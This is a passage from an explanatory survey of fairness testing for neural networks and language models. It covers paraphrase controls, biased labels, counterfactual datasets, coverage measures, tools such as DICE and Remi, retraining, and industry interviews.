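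A control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the demographic edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the words in a set of patient descriptions, a smaller model changed about 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home. It changed 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the words. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless, while a long demographic description would look harmful if the paraphrase were light.

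In a repeat of an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, this time with controls of matching size, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, all for colourful language and none for gender. Repeated sampling alone would have made the model look more sensitive, because the change had more effect than the model's own randomness in 14 of 24 comparisons. But 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

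These results are weak evidence that the models are unbiased. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could miss small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high. The method can find bias when there is enough data. On 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered a model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. Few biographies were that close to 50%, and the change flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. As in the drug example, the flip rate barely showed a consistent bias in one direction.

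Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *When Names Change Verdicts* how a poorly matched control can confuse the result. They gave 11 language models short cases from ten fields, such as lending and hiring, and changed names and other demographic details, the prestige of a source, or the framing of a fact. Decisions flipped in about 5% of control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Demographic changes flipped 2.2% of decisions, changes of prestige 5.8% and changes of framing 5.0%.

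On average, only changing prestige had a larger effect than the control, and the difference was small. The clear effects were in particular fields, especially finance, where changing the prestige of a source flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations. Oddly, substituting a synonym had more than twice the effect of changing a name. One reason may be that Basu and Chakraborty applied a single 5% baseline to all the models, although three of them flipped on 1.3% of all changes or fewer. For such steady models, a 4% flip rate could be a real bias that the shared baseline would hide.

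### When the labels are biased

Every method in this section that measures error relies on the labels. In the earlier case of loan officers who turned down creditworthy women, suppose that 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women were creditworthy, but the officers approved all 60 creditworthy men and only 40 of the creditworthy women. A network trained on these decisions learns to copy them perfectly.

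| | Copies the officers | Approves everyone who is creditworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women approved | 60 / 40 | 60 / 60 |
| Accuracy on the officers' labels | 100% | 90% |
| Men / women approved among those labelled "refuse" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 33% |
| Creditworthy men / women refused | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 |

Measured against these labels, the prejudiced network passes its accuracy test and every test based on error rates, including equalized odds. The fair network is marked wrong on 20 predictions and fails equalized odds because it appears to favour women. A tester who trusted the labels would reject the fair network and release the prejudiced one.

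Retraining does not reveal the bias either. If the officers were consistently prejudiced, every retrained model learns the same pattern, so variance is low and self-consistency is high. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis. To detect it, the bank needs either a record of who repaid or a test that uses no labels.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether a network's prediction for a person would change if a few training labels had been different. A relabeled version of the training data that changes the prediction is a counterfactual dataset. Suppose a network refuses a woman a loan and would also refuse a man with the same file. A paired test would detect no bias, but the network might have approved her if two past refusals of similar women in the training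 data had been approvals.

Testing every possible change is infeasible, because there are about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to change ten labels out of 10,000 and each would require training a new network. Kim, Mitchell and Wang therefore rank the training records by two scores and change the most promising labels first.

The first score treats the network as if it were a linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

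prediction = z<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub>y<sub>n</sub>

If a woman's score is 0.47 and the weight z of a past refusal is 0.04, changing that label from 0 to 1 would raise her score to 0.51 and get her the loan. The other score measures how similarly the network processes two people. It is based on the share of neurons that are active for both or inactive for both, with more weight on neurons near the output. The method averages the two rankings, changes the top-ranked label, retrains the network and checks the prediction. If the prediction has not changed, the method changes more labels, up to a limit.

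On four larger datasets, with a limit of 0.1% of the labels, the method changed the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% when labels were chosen at random. On three small datasets, where the researchers could try every label, the prediction could be changed for 65 of 313 people, and the method found 61 of them. In many cases, one label was enough to change the prediction.

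A changed prediction shows that the decision depended on a few labels, but not that those labels were prejudiced. A prediction near the decision boundary may be sensitive to almost any label. The tester could use the same kind of control here, retraining on the original labels with other seeds and also changing equally influential labels that nobody suspects. If the woman's refusal turns into an approval just as often in these runs as when the suspected refusals are changed, the network is fragile in her case. If it does so only when the suspected refusals change, the bank has a short list of old files to check for evidence of prejudice.

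## Judging test suites, locating causes and retraining

A bank that has found thousands of failing pairs still has to decide when to stop testing and what to repair. With random sampling, the tester can stop once the sample is large enough to rule out failure rates above a threshold chosen in advance. Guided search has no such stopping point, so researchers use adequacy measures, which score how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network.

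### Adequacy measures

The simplest of these, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Two others use each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data as limits. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all these limits that the tests cross, and strong neuron activation coverage is the share of upper limits that they cross. In a network with 100 neurons, tests that cross 20 upper limits and 10 lower ones score 30/200, or 15%, on neuron boundary coverage and 20/100, or 20%, on strong neuron activation coverage.

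Surprise measures instead compare the pattern of neuron outputs for a test input with the patterns for the training data. One version estimates how rare the new pattern is. Another takes the distance from the new pattern to the nearest training record with the same prediction, and divides it by the distance from that record to the nearest one with a different prediction.

None of these measures compares a person with a counterpart. Ten thousand applications from men might activate every neuron in the loan network without showing how it treats women. An adequacy measure could still help a search for discrimination if inputs that score well on it also tend to be discriminatory.

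*Contexts Matter* examines this as part of a larger experiment on the conditions under which researchers evaluate their tools. Of the 53 papers on fairness testing that its researchers reviewed, 41 made one fixed assumption about each of three conditions, and usually an ideal one. The researchers varied these conditions one at a time, with ten settings for each:

- hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers (from 2 to 10)
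- selection bias, by changing each group's share of the records with a given label, mostly between 10% and 90%
- label bias, by changing the share of favourable labels, mostly between 25% and 75%

The study ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets, using five adequacy measures to guide the searches. For each measure, it recorded the adequacy score and the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory. There were 10,800 cases (12 × 3 × 30 × 10), and the study repeated each experiment 30 times.

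The baseline had tuned hyperparameters and no selection or label bias. The tools did better than at baseline at finding discriminatory inputs in 22 of 36 combinations of tool and dataset with selection bias, 23 with label bias and 15 with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Chance could plausibly produce these counts even if the true split were even, at 18 of 36, so they are weak evidence that any of the three conditions generally makes bias easier or harder to find. The particular setting clearly matters, though, because the share of discriminatory inputs differed significantly between at least two of the ten settings in every case the researchers checked.

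The ranking of the tools could also change. On a diabetes dataset, Aequitas had the best average rank for adequacy under ideal conditions and the worst with random hyperparameters. Rankings by discriminatory inputs seem steadier. EIDIG came first or tied for first under all four conditions on the census, bank-marketing, credit-card and COMPAS data, but on the German credit data it was first under ideal conditions and last with label bias.

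The outcome of a comparison that uses one network per dataset may therefore depend as much on the networks as on the tools. The conflicting results for NeuronFair already suggested this.

Neuron coverage and both surprise measures generally rose with the share of discriminatory inputs. The boundary measures were misleading because the researchers treated low values as better, but tests with lower values tended to find a smaller share of discriminatory inputs. When only the hyperparameters varied, most of the correlations were weak. All the correlations combine results from 12 datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

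A tester can't use any coverage level in these results to decide when to stop testing. A random sample of applicants like the bank's own is a better basis for that decision.

### Measuring discrimination in bits

Engineers who receive 10,000 failing pairs also need to know which to examine first. DICE, a tool by Monjezi and colleagues, ranks people by how much the network's scores reveal about their protected attributes, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

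Suppose an applicant has 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes, two races and four age bands. Identifying one of them takes four bits, because 2<sup>4</sup> is 16. DICE runs all the versions and puts those with nearly equal scores (within 0.025) into the same group. If m versions fall into k groups of sizes n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>k</sub>, the two measures are

Shannon measure = log<sub>2</sub>(m) − Σ<sub>i</sub> (n<sub>i</sub>/m) × log<sub>2</sub>(n<sub>i</sub>)

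min-entropy measure = log<sub>2</sub>(k)

Suppose an applicant's 16 versions fall into groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Someone who sees only the score still lacks, on average, (8/16) × 3 + (4/16) × 2 + (2/16) × 1 = 2.125 bits of the 4 needed to identify the version, so the score reveals 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 bits. The min-entropy measure gives log<sub>2</sub>(5), or about 2.3 bits. If another applicant's score depends only on the age band, the versions form four groups of four, and both measures give 2 bits. The two measures therefore rank these applicants in opposite orders.

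DICE searches for people with a high min-entropy value. This value, like HyFair's k-discrimination count, depends only on the number of groups, so a high value doesn't show that the decision changes.

For each person, DICE's search takes two versions from the largest group and changes the unprotected features whose gradients have the same sign for both. This change is likely to split the group. A local phase then generates similar people. With sex as the protected attribute, DICE found 79,000 discriminatory inputs in 15 minutes on census data, while NeuronFair, the next best tool, found 21,600.

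Monjezi and colleagues ran DICE for an hour on each of ten networks. For the census network, each person had 90 versions, and their scores initially fell into about 14 groups. The worst cases DICE found had about 36 groups, or 5.2 bits out of a possible 5.3. The paper's headline figure for this network, 4.05 bits, appears to be an average over the generated cases. About six of the 230,593 cases reached the 5.2-bit maximum, so engineers have a manageable list to start with.

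### Finding and changing the responsible neurons

DICE then looks for the layer of the network responsible. For each layer, it measures the largest difference in outputs between versions of the same person, and picks the layer where this difference grows most relative to earlier layers. If the differences in three successive layers are 2, 3 and 12, the growth is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 at the second layer and (12 − 3)/3 = 3 at the third, so DICE picks the third.

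Within that layer, it fixes one neuron's output at about zero, then at a positive value, and counts the score groups each time. It considers only values that cost the network at most five percentage points of accuracy. The neuron whose setting changes the count most is the main suspect, and leaving it at the better setting repairs the network directly, without retraining. These are four of the results:

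| Data | Neuron setting | Average score groups per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | On | 6.42 → 2.29 | 100% → 98% |
| Bank marketing | On | 5.95 → 3.16 | 92.3% → 89.3% |
| Census | Off | 22.68 → 18.22 | 88.2% → 85% |
| Heart disease | On | 6.91 → 6.59 | 96% → 91.6% |

The repair of the student network seems worthwhile, with 64% fewer groups and a two-point loss of accuracy. The bank-marketing repair is less impressive than it looks because it removes most of the network's advantage over a constant answer. Accuracy drops to 89.3%, and a network can reach about 88% on that data by predicting that no customer will subscribe.

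The table counts score groups, not changed decisions, and a repair can reduce one without reducing the other. Holding almost any highly active neuron at a constant value may also make scores vary less. As a control, an engineer could hold other neurons in the same layer constant, choosing ones that react little to the protected attributes, and compare how many decisions still change.

Monjezi and colleagues also suggest that a fault in the input layer points to discrimination in the training data. But discriminatory training data need not cause a fault in that layer. If a network learned to copy prejudiced loan officers, the neurons that reproduce their prejudice may be in any layer.

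### Rules that describe where a program discriminates

Akash and colleagues look for regions of the input space instead of neurons. Their tool, Remi, compares each person with a counterpart and labels the pair "fair" if the outcomes match and "unfair" if they differ. It then trains a decision tree to predict this label. Each path to an "unfair" result is a readable rule, which the researchers call a fairness invariant, after the loop invariants used to prove facts about programs.

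In the hiring program from the first section, one rule covers 301 of the 2,250 people whose outcome flipped:

- college rank above 14.6 and at most 17.25
- experience above 11.99 and at most 14.84 years
- a counterpart in the ethnic group whose rank is raised
- a counterpart's rank above 17.85 and at most 22.95

The earlier applicant has rank 17, 13 years of experience and a counterpart of rank 22, and so satisfies all four conditions. The rule also shows the cause, which is that ethnicity changes the decision by changing the rank.

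Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the flipped outcomes, although the fault is simple. For an applicant outside the group whose rank is above 5, adding 5 to the rank changes the decision exactly when

−5 < experience − rank ≤ 0

This is a diagonal strip on a chart of experience against rank. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the strip with many small rectangles. It does better when the faulty region is a rectangle. In a small program for predicting reoffending, the single rule "age at most 20.5 and at most 3.5 prior offences" covered all 206 discriminatory cases.

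Remi can also use its rules as guardrails, referring anyone who matches a rule to a human reviewer instead of letting the program decide. In the hiring program this reduced the discriminatory cases from 2,250 to 2, but it also referred 2,670 people whom the program treated fairly. Reviewers may be biased too, and the count of remaining cases doesn't include their decisions.

The rules are much harder to read for neural networks. For one census network, Remi produced 449 rules with an average of 19 conditions each, though a single rule with four conditions covered about half of the discriminatory inputs. The researchers compared guardrails with retraining on discriminatory inputs from three tools. For the same network, the number of discriminatory inputs changed as follows:

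| Source of the inputs | Before | After retraining | With guardrails instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 7,571 | 4,111 |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 15,687 | 4,234 |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 13,338 | 4,294 |

The guardrails' reductions are 43%, 84% and 89%, but about the same number of inputs remains in each row. The percentages differ because the tools started with very different numbers of inputs. This also helps explain why the paper gives its best reduction as 70% in one place and 84% in another, while its detailed results go up to 95%.

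### Retraining on discriminatory inputs

Most developers of search tools propose repairing the network by retraining it with some of the discriminatory inputs added to the training data. Invented applicants have no ground-truth label, so the engineer must choose one label for both members of each pair. A poor choice can teach the network to treat both applicants equally but classify both incorrectly.

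*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* reports retraining networks with a random 5% of the inputs ADF had generated, then sampling random individuals to estimate how often the retrained networks discriminated. On tabular data, the rate fell by 57.2% on average, compared with 45.1% after retraining on inputs from Aequitas and 49.1% on inputs from SG.

| Data and attribute | Before | After retraining with ADF's inputs |
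|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.88% | 2.26% |
| Census, race | 9.75% | 6.15% |
| Census, sex | 3.14% | 1.65% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.19% |
| German credit, age | 27.93% | 12.05% |
| German credit, sex | 7.68% | 3.93% |

The 60.2% reduction reported for text was measured differently. Random words rarely form a meaningful comment, so the researchers used ADF to generate a separate set of discriminatory texts from the test data, about 156,000 per setting. On average, 60.2% of these texts no longer caused unequal predictions after retraining. This figure covers only known failures, and a retrained network may also fail on texts it treated fairly before.

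### Whether the gain holds for another generator

An engineer who retrains a network on ADF's inputs and tests it with ADF again may only learn that ADF now finds fewer discriminatory inputs. The tabular results avoid this problem because the test inputs came from random sampling. They show a real fall in the overall rate of discrimination, though it was modest for race in the census data.

In a small test across text generators, the researchers retrained two networks on texts from three other gradient-based methods and tested them on texts from the original version of ADF. Between 57% and 68% of the failures disappeared, compared with 57% and 64% when the training texts also came from that version. The gain therefore carried over between generators, but they all use gradients to replace words, so it is unclear whether it would hold for a very different kind of search.

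GRFT and PyFair both found discriminatory inputs in retrained networks that gradient searches had missed. Retraining can make discrimination rarer while leaving cases that a different tool can find, so a bank should keep at least one test generator out of the retraining and use it only for the final test, alongside a random sample.

### What happens to accuracy

Akash and colleagues retrained 12 census networks on inputs from each of three tools. Accuracy stayed at 80% or above in 30 of the 36 cases. In five others, it fell to 76% and the F1 score was 0. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the network finds, so these networks had practically stopped identifying people with high incomes.

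The bank-marketing networks did worse after retraining on Themis's inputs. Accuracy fell from about 89% to 15%, 23% and 57% in three of the eight. Checking only accuracy would have missed the failure of three others, which kept an accuracy of 88% but had an F1 score of 0 because they had practically stopped identifying customers who would subscribe.

Retraining on Themis's inputs also increased the reported number of discriminatory inputs in 15 of the 20 networks, but these counts are suspect. Four of the five census networks with an F1 score of 0 have either 11,208 or 11,209 reported discriminatory inputs after retraining, although they came from three different starting networks. A network that gives nearly everyone the same answer should treat very few counterparts differently. The accuracy results clearly show that careless retraining can make a network less accurate, but the counts are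 weak evidence that guardrails remove more discrimination.

The ADF researchers added only a small share of their generated inputs, so the bad results may come from the mixture and labels Akash and colleagues used rather than from retraining itself. An engineer can reduce the risk by trying several amounts of added data and checking accuracy for each group and each answer. Training each version more than once also makes it less likely that a good result is due to chance.

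### Fairness testing in a software company

The interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues give some idea of how far these methods have spread among working engineers. The 22 interviewees included nine data scientists, four testers, four designers and three programmers. They worked on four projects: a translator from sign language to Portuguese text, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

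They described three kinds of fairness check. One was to test the system on different people, for example across a range of skin tones. Another was to check whether a model stayed consistent on unfamiliar inputs, and the third was to check whether the training data represented each group well enough. Several said they had not thoroughly tested extreme changes in the data, such as large variations in lighting.

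Data scientists did most of this work, and professional testers mainly helped to define scenarios. Teams edited images, for instance by changing people's shirts or the appearance of their hands, and generated artificial examples of groups missing from the data. They also relied on accuracy, precision and recall, which detect accuracy faults but reveal bias only if calculated separately for each group. One participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

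The participants said that pressure for quick results prevented deeper investigation, that they lacked clear measures of bias and data on some groups, and that many colleagues had no experience testing AI. They rarely used research tools. To explain this, de Souza Santos and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the tools, which found that many are hard to learn, poorly documented, difficult to configure and no longer maintained.

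A further reason may be that most of the search tools change a field in a table, while at least three of the four projects worked with images or language. A team building a sign-language translator would first need a reliable way to change a signer's skin tone in a video without altering the signs.
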